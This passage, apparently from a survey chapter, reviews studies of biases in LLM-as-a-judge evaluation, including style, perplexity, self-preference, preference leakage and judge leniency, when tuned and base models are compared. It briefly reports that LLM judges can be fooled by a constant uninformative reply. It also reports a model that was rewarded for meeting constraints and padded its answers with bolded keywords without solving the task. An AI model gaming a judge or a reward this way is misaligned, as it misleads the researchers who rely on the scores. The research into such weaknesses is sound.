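Answers of equal length can still differ in tone, layout and fluency. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied these differences using a tuned Llama-3-8B model's answers to the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in different styles and told it not to change or remove any factual claim. For comparison, they also changed one important fact in each original answer by hand. GPT-4o-mini then judged every version against the same anchor.

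| Change to the answers | Loss of the original score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| An obnoxious, irritating tone | 96% |

The false answers kept the confident tone of the originals. For example, a claim that a condition always held became a claim that it never did. The judge penalised these answers far less than short answers with their facts intact. None of the changes isolates the effect of confidence, because none of the rewrites made true claims sound hesitant. The study also has no human scores for the rewritten answers. People would dislike an obnoxious assistant too, so the 96% loss is partly legitimate, and the very short answers may have lost useful explanation.

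Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, along with an overall one. Across the models they tested, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Style may decide the verdict, or a judge that has already picked a winner may then give that answer a high style score. The correlation doesn't establish which comes first. Either way, asking a judge to score style and correctness separately doesn't guarantee independent measurements of them.

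Formatting may explain part of the result in the last row of Zhao and colleagues' results. They asked GPT-3.5 to improve the structure of the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses while keeping the content, and suggested changes such as bullet points and a different level of detail. Training on the rewritten responses raised the win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, even though the model's answers became slightly shorter. The rewriting could also add detail, so the gain may not come from formatting alone.

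One remedy is to have a third model rewrite both answers in a common style before the judge reads them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that this helps reduce judges' preference for their own answers. With a base model, there is an extra risk that the rewriting model corrects mistakes or deletes repetition that a user would have seen, so a sample of the rewritten answers needs checking against the originals. Dubois and colleagues suggest another option, adding features such as the presence of lists to the length regression. This leaves the answers untouched but corrects only for features that the researcher thought to measure.

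### Familiar text

Fluent text tends to resemble the text on which the judge was trained. A common measure of this is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next token. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues compared perplexity with ordinary judging on eight datasets with existing human scores. They prompted several models to score answers in three ways: for general quality, for a named criterion, and for a criterion with a full rubric explaining each score. They also calculated each answer's perplexity under the open models, without asking for a judgement.

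The full rubrics added little beyond naming the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.414 with the general prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name, and 0.469 with the full rubric. For criteria about text quality, perplexity did better than prompting, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44. Rubrics helped more with less common criteria, such as how engaging a story was.

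These results suggest that judges rely heavily on what they learned in training about good text and less on the rubric. They don't prove it, because a judge could follow a rubric closely and still agree with people no more than before. The perplexity finding shows that predictable text is often good, so some preference for it would be reasonable.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives more direct evidence of bias by comparing judges with people on the same pairs of answers. Nearly all the judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people. But in *Fairness or Fluency?*, which compared answers in different languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4.

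A judge that is itself a tuned chatbot can probably predict a conventional assistant's answer better than a base model's drift into a forum thread, so a preference for familiar text would favour the tuned model. But a sentence repeated twenty times is also very predictable, so the same preference could sometimes help a base model that is stuck in a loop. Where the judge's token probabilities are available, researchers can record them for both answers and check whether the judge tends to choose the more predictable one.

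### A judge's preference for its own answers

A judge also tends to favour answers that it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this using news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. In pairwise tests, all three models tended to favour their own summaries. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose or fell roughly in line.

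Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their sources. On one of two datasets, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which suggests that apparent authorship can itself influence a judge. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset. They accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions with known answers. On MATH-500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and the judge chose its own, that choice was correct 96.57% of the time for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.16% for Llama-3.3-70B. But when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time. Both results are possible because Qwen's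 answer was seldom the wrong one of the two.

Even the 86% may not be due to authorship, since a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to judge the solutions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a control for this. The researchers replaced a judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, and measured how likely the judge was to choose the substitute. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared with the substitutes, leaving 10.4% that might depend on authorship.

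When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summarisation test, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary, by about 18 points on one dataset and 23 on the other. Some self-preference remained for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500, where it fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, although this result is based on only 20 problems. Chen and colleagues had found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with the new control the benefit was inconsistent.

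Hiding the models' names does little to stop a judge from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. A simple precaution is to choose a judge that is neither of the two models being compared. Most measurements of the judged gain already use such a judge, but the tuned model may have learned from the judge's answers.

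### Models trained on the judge's data

Developers often fine-tune on answers written by a stronger model and then use the same model, or a relative, as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the resulting bias its name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and used the three sets of answers to fine-tune separate copies of two base models. All three models that wrote the answers then judged the tuned copies against each other.

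The leakage score compares the win rates that a copy receives from two judges. If it wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50%. The 60% from its own teacher is a fifth higher than that average, so the score is 20%. The final score averages the results for the two copies.

| Teachers compared | Copies of Mistral-7B | Copies of Qwen-2.5-14B |
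|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The size of the effect depends on the pair of teachers. Gemini may be the only judge that strongly favours its own students, or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each favours the other's students as much as its own. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure only the disagreement between two judges.

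Li and colleagues measured leakage under several conditions, with Mistral as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers. Leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series rather than the teachers themselves, and to 2.8% when they came from older series by the same companies. Leakage also grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher. When four of the teacher's answers were placed in the prompt instead of being used for training, leakage was −2.7%. A tuned model might therefore gain an unfair advantage over a prompted base model even if both used examples from the same teacher.

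The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, but BERT, a much smaller language model trained for the task, identified which of the three copies had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore carry traces of the teacher, some of them stylistic. Rewriting the answers to neutralise style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

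Leakage also affects one of the best-known early results, GPT-4's evaluation of Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues found that the three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, than in Chatbot Arena's human votes. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect in practice, because it covers only three models and the gap could have other causes, such as response length.

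### Separating kinship from quality

A judge can appear to favour its own model family when that family's answers are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four, with no model judging its own output. Qwen looked very biased when its support for its own family's answers was compared with its support for the other families' answers, and Yi looked hardly biased at all. But Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

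To correct for this, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The support P that judge family j gives to candidate family c is

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here μ is the average, a is how much the judge supports candidates in general, b is the quality of the candidate, and γ is any extra support for that pairing of judge and candidate. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen with that of other judges cancels b, because the candidate is the same. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other three gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's difference was also 7.6 points, and the differences across the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect remained after controlling for length and blind human verdicts.

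Judges seem to favour answers from their own model family partly because those answers are more familiar. On average, each token of a same-family answer was about twice as probable to the judge as a token of an answer from another family. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't measure cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found some self-preference even among the answers that were most predictable to the judges.

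Sharing a model family with the judge should affect the judged gain less than being tuned on the judge's outputs. If the judge, the base model and the tuned model are all Qwen models, any preference for Qwen's writing can help both the base and tuned versions, but if the judge generated the tuning data, any preference for its own writing helps only the tuned model.

A related judge's bias matters more when the two models are closely matched. A leakage score of 23.6% between two evenly matched copies corresponds to win rates of about 62% with one judge and 38% with the other. If a neutral judge would give 50%, the related judge multiplies the odds of a win by about 1.6. The same factor would raise a true win rate of 97% over a weak baseline to only 98%, but against a well-prompted baseline it could turn a tie into an apparent gain of 12 points.

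A practical way to check for leakage is to have a model from an unrelated family judge the same answers. If the measured gain shrinks, leakage may be the cause, or the second judge may just be worse at telling good answers from bad. Fine-tuning a second copy of the untuned model on data from the second judge's family can distinguish these explanations. If each judge favours the copy trained on its own family's data, leakage is more likely.

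## Do measurements without a judge confirm the gain?

A second judge from an unrelated family may still share the first one's preference for length and polish. Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem because a program compares each output with a key or runs a short function on it. These tests often show that instruction fine-tuning improves the form of a model's answers, with much smaller gains, and sometimes losses, in knowledge and reasoning. However, a program can mark a right answer wrong because of its form, which can make a base model look less able than it is.

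### How much of the gain is format?

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 new ones. Each instruction contained a definition of the task and one or two worked examples. They trained other copies of the model on deliberately damaged instructions. In one version, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to lists of the allowed labels and removed the definitions of other tasks. In another, they gave the worked examples outputs that were of the right kind but wrong for their inputs.

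Copies trained with the reduced definitions did almost as well on new tasks as copies trained with the full ones. Misleading examples did almost no harm with up to 50 training items per task, and only slight harm with 200. However, each experiment damaged only one part of the instruction. Copies with reduced definitions still had two correct examples, and copies with misleading examples still had the full definition. The results therefore show that the model could do nearly as well with one part damaged, but not that it ignored the instructions altogether.

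For classification tasks, Kung and Peng also measured how often the output was one of the allowed labels. This makes it possible to split the score in two:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of valid outputs} \times \text{accuracy among valid outputs}$$

Before tuning, 27% of T5's outputs were valid labels and 12.78% were correct, so about 47% of the valid ones were correct. After training on one item per task, 97% were valid and 43% were correct, or about 44% of the valid ones. Tuning more than tripled the score without making the valid answers more accurate, though this comparison is rough because the untuned model may have given valid labels mostly on easy tasks. Picking an allowed label at random scored 42.6%. With 200 items per task, the score reached 52%, so longer training did teach the model something besides the labels.

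A tuned model can have the same problem. T0, an earlier instruction-tuned model, scored 34.03%, which is worse than guessing, but only 65% of its outputs were valid. When Kung and Peng restricted its decoding to the allowed labels, it scored 51.31%. The same restriction raised their own tuned T5 only from 44.29% to 47.12%, so T0 now scored higher than T5.

The untrained LLaMA-7B baseline scored 4.4% on these tasks, and the tuned model scored 59.2%. Random guessing among the labels would have produced 38 points of that 55-point gain. Learning the format helps anyone who needs a label, but restricted decoding can provide much of that benefit without training. The models tested were from 2023 or earlier and had at most 7 billion parameters, and Kung and Peng note that larger models may behave differently.

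### Imitating ChatGPT

Open-ended answers have no list of valid labels, but they have a recognisable style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on as many as 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. They asked 71 crowdworkers to compare the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings as a judge showed the same trends.

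The researchers were at first surprised by how good the models seemed. But when they ran tests with known answers, they found that training on the conversations brought no improvement over the base model on MMLU, the coding test HumanEval, or Natural Questions, which asks for facts from Wikipedia. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions without worked examples. ChatGPT scored 31 in that setting.

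| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most training did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of outputs before tuning and 98% after. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, a tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the substance completely wrong. Crowdworkers who don't know the field can easily miss such errors.

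Some of the drop on Natural Questions may still be due to format. The test counts only exact matches, so the right name inside a chatty sentence scores zero. Format may also explain some of the rise in the last row, since the answers in that training data were only a few words long. The flat HumanEval score doesn't contradict the crowdworkers' ratings, because Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts as too hard for the crowdworkers to review. The raters were responding to a real improvement, since the base models often failed to follow instructions at all and the tuned ones stayed on task, but their approval isn't evidence of new knowledge.

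### When judges and tests rank models differently

Feuer and colleagues, who ran the style experiments in the last section, also compared how different benchmarks ranked eight leading models of 2024. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have known answers, correlated at 0.94 with each other. Arena-Hard, which uses a judge, correlated at 0.81 with people's votes in Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. With so few models, a standard 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. All eight models were also strong, and the rankings would probably agree more closely if base models were included.

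Their own training comparisons are more informative. They collected 19 tests of knowledge (including mathematics, coding and reasoning), instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 questions in total, and ran them on versions of Llama-3-8B that were trained differently.

| Training | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu instructions | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
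| Magpie instructions | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then preference training | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The judge scored the Magpie model four times as high as the Tulu model, but the Tulu model did better in all three groups of tests. A researcher with only the judge's scores would therefore have picked the dataset that tested worse. Preference training then added 22.8 points to the judge's score and 5 points to the safety score, but lowered the knowledge score by 1.8 points. The small rise in instruction following is within the margin of error.

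Instruction fine-tuning did improve test scores. Across the datasets that Feuer and colleagues compared, training on more instructions raised the scores in all three groups, most of all for instruction following. Only the judge's score didn't follow this pattern. But they used a single judge benchmark, and its prompts differ from the test questions, so the Magpie model may have been better at the kind of request in that benchmark.

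Tests without a judge are also sensitive to how researchers run them. A tuned Mistral-7B averaged 14.1 on LiveBench with one chat template and 3.8 with another.

### Base and tuned models on the same questions

In January 2026, Munjal and colleagues reported more cases in which tuning appeared to hurt. Besides the school mathematics problems already described, they used MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. Without worked examples, the base version solved more of these than the tuned version in six of eight pairs. Llama3-70B solved 51.7% before tuning and 44.9% after. On Math-500, a harder mathematics test, tuning raised Llama3-3B from 29.0% to 67.2% but made little difference to the largest models.

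As in the school mathematics test, the base models' 20 attempts varied much more than the tuned models', and one right answer was enough to solve a question. This favours the base models when the answer is a small whole number that a model can guess, as it is for many clinical scores. It may explain why the base Qwen3-0.6B solved 93% of the diagnosis questions, while the tuned Kimi-K2, with about a trillion parameters, solved 68%. On questions about dates, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the same small model solved 5%.

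The two largest losses on MedCalc, 33 points for Llama3-3B and 23 for SmolLM-3B, may be unreliable. The two base models have identical scores to two decimal places in six of the seven categories, which is very unlikely for different models and suggests an error in the evaluation or the table.

Even the program that marks the answers can create a gap between tuned and base models. On Math-500, one grader scored the tuned Qwen3-14B 10.8 points below its base version, and another scored it 0.8 points below. Munjal and colleagues checked by hand and found that the second grader had rejected a correct fraction because the model used a different typesetting command for it. Both graders rejected "C" where the key had "(C)". Munjal and colleagues also report that tuned models did much worse on altered versions of the mathematics problems, but they list no base models for that test, so the result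 doesn't show that tuning made the models more fragile.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, avoided both sampling and answer extraction. They asked about the US population, for example whether a person of a given age and sex has diabetes, and compared the models' probabilities with survey data. Their main method reads the probability that the model gives each answer letter and rescales these to add up to one. If a model gives "yes" 1% and "no" 3%, its answer counts as 25% "yes", and the other 96% doesn't matter. They also averaged over different orders of the options, because models can favour a letter. The score is

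$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{guess}}},\; 0\right)$$

where D is the distance between the predicted and the real percentages. The guess is the better of two simple ones, an even split or always the more common answer.

They compared five pairs of base and tuned models on 94 such tasks. Overall, the tuned version matched or beat the base version in every pair, though the tuned DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models did worse on some tasks. All the scores were low, and the best was about 17 out of 100. Tuning therefore seems to change this kind of knowledge only a little once the format no longer counts. But the formula turns every result worse than guessing into zero, so it would miss changes among the weakest results.

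*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (October 2026) reports a larger loss. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.880 and the tuned version 0.59. The researchers gave the tuned model the same text-completion prompt as the base model to check whether the prompt was responsible, and concluded that the model had forgotten facts. Another explanation is that the model still had the facts but they were harder to bring out with those prompts. Because the size of the loss varied between models, the researchers attribute it to the particular tuning run rather than to instruction fine-tuning in general.

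### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval, from 2023, comes closer than knowledge tests to measuring what instruction fine-tuning is mainly meant to improve. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one to three constraints, such as a word count or a required keyword, and a short program checks each constraint. Tuning raised the IFEval score of the diffusion model that Qin and colleagues tested by more than 40 points, so in this case a measurement without a judge does confirm a large gain.

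A base model can also meet some constraints by accident, such as a maximum length by stopping after a sentence or a minimum length by rambling. It is therefore worth also running the checker on the irrelevant replies that set the judge's floor.

IFEval has only 25 kinds of constraint, and many developers now train on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, IFBench, with 58 new kinds of constraint and 300 prompts. Tulu-3-8B, a fully tuned model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. The version with only instruction fine-tuning scored 72.8 and 20.7. A high IFEval score may therefore reflect practice on those 25 constraints more than a general ability to follow instructions. IFBench has its own training set of 29 further constraints, so it may soon become familiar to models too.

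*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes MulDimIF, a later test with 1,200 samples that code can check. *LIFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark that also specifies what an answer must contain and includes constraints on only part of the answer. Some well-known tests still need a judge, though. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers on FollowBench, because code can't check its instructions. InFoBench, which An and colleagues used for response tuning, also relies on a judge.

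### What a disagreement means

Sometimes the judge correctly scores a model lower even though the program scores it higher. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an earlier version of Tulu-3-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for meeting constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When they trained the base Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, it scored 87.8 on IFEval, but its win rate on AlpacaEval was 1.1%. One output shows how this can happen. The prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices, and required certain keywords, highlighting and at least 972 words. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold without solving the problem.

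Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score answers against the prompts with the constraints removed. It preferred the model from before this training, while the program scored the trained model higher. Both results are valid, because GPT-4.1 assessed the task and the program assessed the constraints. Rewarding general quality as well as the constraints brought the AlpacaEval win rate back to 31.6%, with an IFEval score of 86.1.

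A disagreement between the judge and the program is evidence of judge error only if both check the same output for the same property. They did when GPT-4 accepted wrong mathematics answers as correct. Vicuna's gain was small on MMLU and large according to the judge, but both results can be correct because the exam and the open-ended questions tested different abilities.

To separate the two cases, a researcher can run the judge on prompts with known answers and sort the pairs by which model was right. Suppose there are 200 prompts, and the judge prefers the tuned model's answer as follows:

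| Which answers are correct | Prompts | Judge prefers the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 140 | 126 |
| Only the tuned model's | 40 | 38 |
| Only the base model's | 20 | 14 |

The tuned model's accuracy is only 10 percentage points higher, but its win rate is 89%. Only 16 of the judge's verdicts contradict the answer key, 2 in the second row and 14 in the third. Correcting them all would lower the win rate to 83%, so judge error explains little of the difference between the two measures. Most of the difference comes from the 140 pairs in which the two models were equally accurate.

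The judge's choice in those pairs may be justified, for example by a clearer explanation or an answer that stopped where it should. Pairs in which both answers are wrong should be counted separately, because a confident, well-organised answer may win easily even though it could mislead a reader more than the base model's obvious failure would.

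## Why might a judge score an untrained baseline well?

An untrained baseline sometimes scores nearly as well as the tuned model or even beats it. The baseline may be good, the judge may be wrong, or a pipeline fault may have kept the intended answers from reaching the judge. It takes observations beyond the score to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | What a researcher would observe |
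|---|---|
| The baseline is good | People who don't know which model wrote an answer accept it too, and the judge rejects deliberately bad answers |
| The judge is wrong | People reject answers that the judge accepts, or the judge's choice changes when two answers swap places |
| The pipeline is broken | The text in the judge's prompt differs from the model's real output, or the output came from the wrong model or prompt |

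More than one explanation can apply to the same result.

### A baseline that deserves its score

In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested nine models, including four base models and their chat versions, on 400 quiz questions from TriviaQA, with five worked examples in the prompt. People and a range of judges, including Llama-3-8B, marked the answers against a list of acceptable ones. The table shows the percentage of answers marked correct.

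| Model | People, base | People, chat | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.50 | 56.00 | 76.00 | 73.25 |
| Llama-2-13B | 72.75 | 56.50 | 83.25 | 82.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 83.75 | 72.25 | 91.50 | 85.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.75 | 60.75 | 81.75 | 76.00 |

The human markers found the base version better in every pair. Short factual questions with worked examples suit a base model, so a high baseline score in this setting is no reason to doubt the judge's scores.

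But the Llama-3-8B judge was also wrong, because it passed far too many answers. For Llama-2-13B, it shrank a 16-point difference to half a point. The same kind of error can hide a gain from tuning.

### How judge errors shrink a gain

Suppose that the judge marks every answer as good or bad, and that a share θ of the answers really is good. The judge accepts a fraction q₁ of the good answers, its sensitivity, which adds θq₁ to the pass rate. It rejects a fraction q₀ of the bad answers, its specificity, and wrongly accepts the rest, which adds (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The judged pass rate is therefore

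$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler points out that the equation also applies to win rates, if θ is the share of comparisons people would award to the model.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 27% of the base model's answers (0.09 + 0.18) if 10% of them are good, and 55% of the tuned model's answers (0.45 + 0.10) if 50% of them are good. The last column of the table shows the results if the judge's specificity is only 0.55 on the base model's answers and stays at 0.8 on the tuned model's.

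| | True share of good answers | Judged, same specificity | Judged, lower specificity on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 27% | 49.5% |
| Tuned model | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Gain in points | 40 | 28 | 5.5 |

When the error rates are the same for both models, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

$$p_T - p_B = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)(\theta_T - \theta_B)$$

The factor in the first bracket is Youden's J, here 0.7, so the measured gain is 70% of the true gain. The measured gain can have the wrong sign only if J is negative or the judge's error rates differ between the two models. For example, with a specificity of 0.45 on the base model's answers, the judge would pass 58.5% of them and rank the base model above the tuned one.

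A weak baseline's pass rate is especially sensitive to the judge's specificity because most of the baseline's answers are bad. In this example, each point of specificity the judge loses on the base model's answers raises the model's pass rate by 0.9 points.

Judges' error rates differ depending on which model's answers they mark. Fiedler had Mistral Large mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. On biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so low that the judge may have been guessing. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3 on the same subject. The differences were much smaller in mathematics. Fiedler compared two unrelated models, so the figures don't show how J changes when a model is tuned.

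Thakur and colleagues' results suggest that such a change could favour either side. If Llama-3-8B accepted all the correct answers, it must also have accepted about 39% of the wrong answers from the base Llama-2-13B and 60% of those from the chat version. In that case, the judge's leniency helped the tuned model more.

The equation also shows why a researcher can't tell from the pass rate alone why a baseline scored well. A rate of 49.5% could come from a model with 10% good answers and a judge with a specificity of 0.55, or from a model with 42% good answers and a judge with a specificity of 0.8.

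### Lenient judges

To estimate leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, whatever the answer. A value of P₊ above 0.5 means that the judge tends to pass an answer when it can't assess it properly. On this assumption the error rates are

$$q_1 = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad 1-q_0 = (1-P_c)P_+$$

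Subtracting the second from the first leaves P_c, so P_c equals Youden's J. The next table uses their estimates to calculate each judge's error rates, and then how a model with 10% good answers would score.

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | A true 10% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% | 18% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% | 20% |
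| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 19% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | over 99% | 34% | 40% |

All five judges accept nearly every good answer and differ mainly in how many bad ones they accept. Another judge, JudgeLM-7B, has an estimated P₊ of only 0.19, which would make it strict. But it passed 69.5% of the base Llama-2-7B's answers, while people passed 62.5%, so that estimate is doubtful.

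These judges had a list of correct answers to compare with. Without one, judges tend to give scores near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found this with 12 judge models and answers to 5,000 prompts, and suggests that judges rate generously because most answers look strong in isolation. A baseline may therefore do better when the judge scores each answer separately than when it compares the baseline's answer with the tuned model's.

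A researcher can ask the judge to mark more strictly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had gpt-oss-120b rate four models' explanations of their answers on a sentiment classification task. With the ordinary prompt, the models' average coherence scores ranged from 4.84 to 4.89 out of 5. After Overton added three instructions to be a harsh but fair critic, the averages fell to between 3.63 and 4.50, and the scores spread out more. However, relevance stayed at almost exactly 5 for every model, and Overton had no human ratings to show whether the harsher scores were more accurate. Harsher marking raises specificity but can lower sensitivity, and J depends only on their sum.

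A judge can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, the judge wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, so its specificity was about 97% and its sensitivity 85%. It sometimes failed accurate but incomplete answers that the human raters accepted. If 10% of a model's answers were good, this judge would pass about 11%. The judge had the official answer to each question, which probably made mistakes easier to spot.

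### Partly right answers and stock replies

A base model's answer often starts on the right topic and then leaves something out or drifts off topic. Judges miss these errors more often than plain mistakes. Thakur and colleagues sorted the errors in 900 answers from a 7-billion-parameter base Llama model. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but 33.9% of those that gave only part of the required answer. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%.

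One of the paper's example questions asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counts as wrong because it omits the numbers of the last three, though many teachers would accept it. The human markers had a written rule against incomplete answers, but the judge prompt printed in the paper doesn't include it. Some of the judges' apparent leniency may come from this difference in instructions. Adding detailed guidelines slightly improved the best judges' agreement with people but reduced it for several weaker judges.

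In a simpler test, Thakur and colleagues gave their judges replies that contained no answer. They used "Yes" for every question, then "Sure", then the question itself. Most judges rejected the repeated question, but some accepted "Yes" or "Sure" surprisingly often. Llama-2-70B accepted many of these replies, although it had agreed with people fairly well on real answers. The researchers suspect that a judge given an irrelevant reply may grade one of the reference answers instead, but they didn't test this.

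Recent judges given a detailed reference can do much better. In *GPBam*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) used three judges to mark essays on 81 German public-law exam cases and took the middle score. To check the scale, they also submitted three artificial answers to each case. The reference solution scored 100. A repetition of the case's facts scored 0, and so did the expert solution to a different case, which was fluent and full of legal citations but irrelevant.

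As Al Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge, this was an easy test, because the judges could compare each essay with the correct solution. It doesn't show that they would mark a poor but relevant essay accurately. A judge that is strict with good essays may not be strict with bad ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strictest of the three judges for 25 of the 32 models tested but the most lenient for the four weakest. It gave Llama-3.1-8B an average of 7.65 points, while gpt-oss-120b gave it 3.46.

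Judges without a reference answer may be much easier to fool. In October 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that giving the same uninformative reply to every prompt could earn top scores on benchmarks graded by language models.

### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge that can't solve a problem has little basis for rejecting a confident wrong solution. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *No Free Labels*. They had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. People marked six models' answers, and the judges were given pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

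The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers in the first version of the paper, measured by Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Expert's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

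GPT-4o's own answer helped as a reference when it was correct and hurt when it was wrong. An expert's answer helped in both cases and mattered more than the judge's size. Across all questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert's reference had a κ of 0.56, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without one. An April 2026 revision of the paper reports the same pattern.

On the hardest questions, this kind of error can make any two models look equal. If J is zero, the judge passes a share 1 − q₀ of the answers, regardless of how many are good. A tuned model that solves problems too hard for the judge may then score no higher on them than a baseline that writes confident nonsense.

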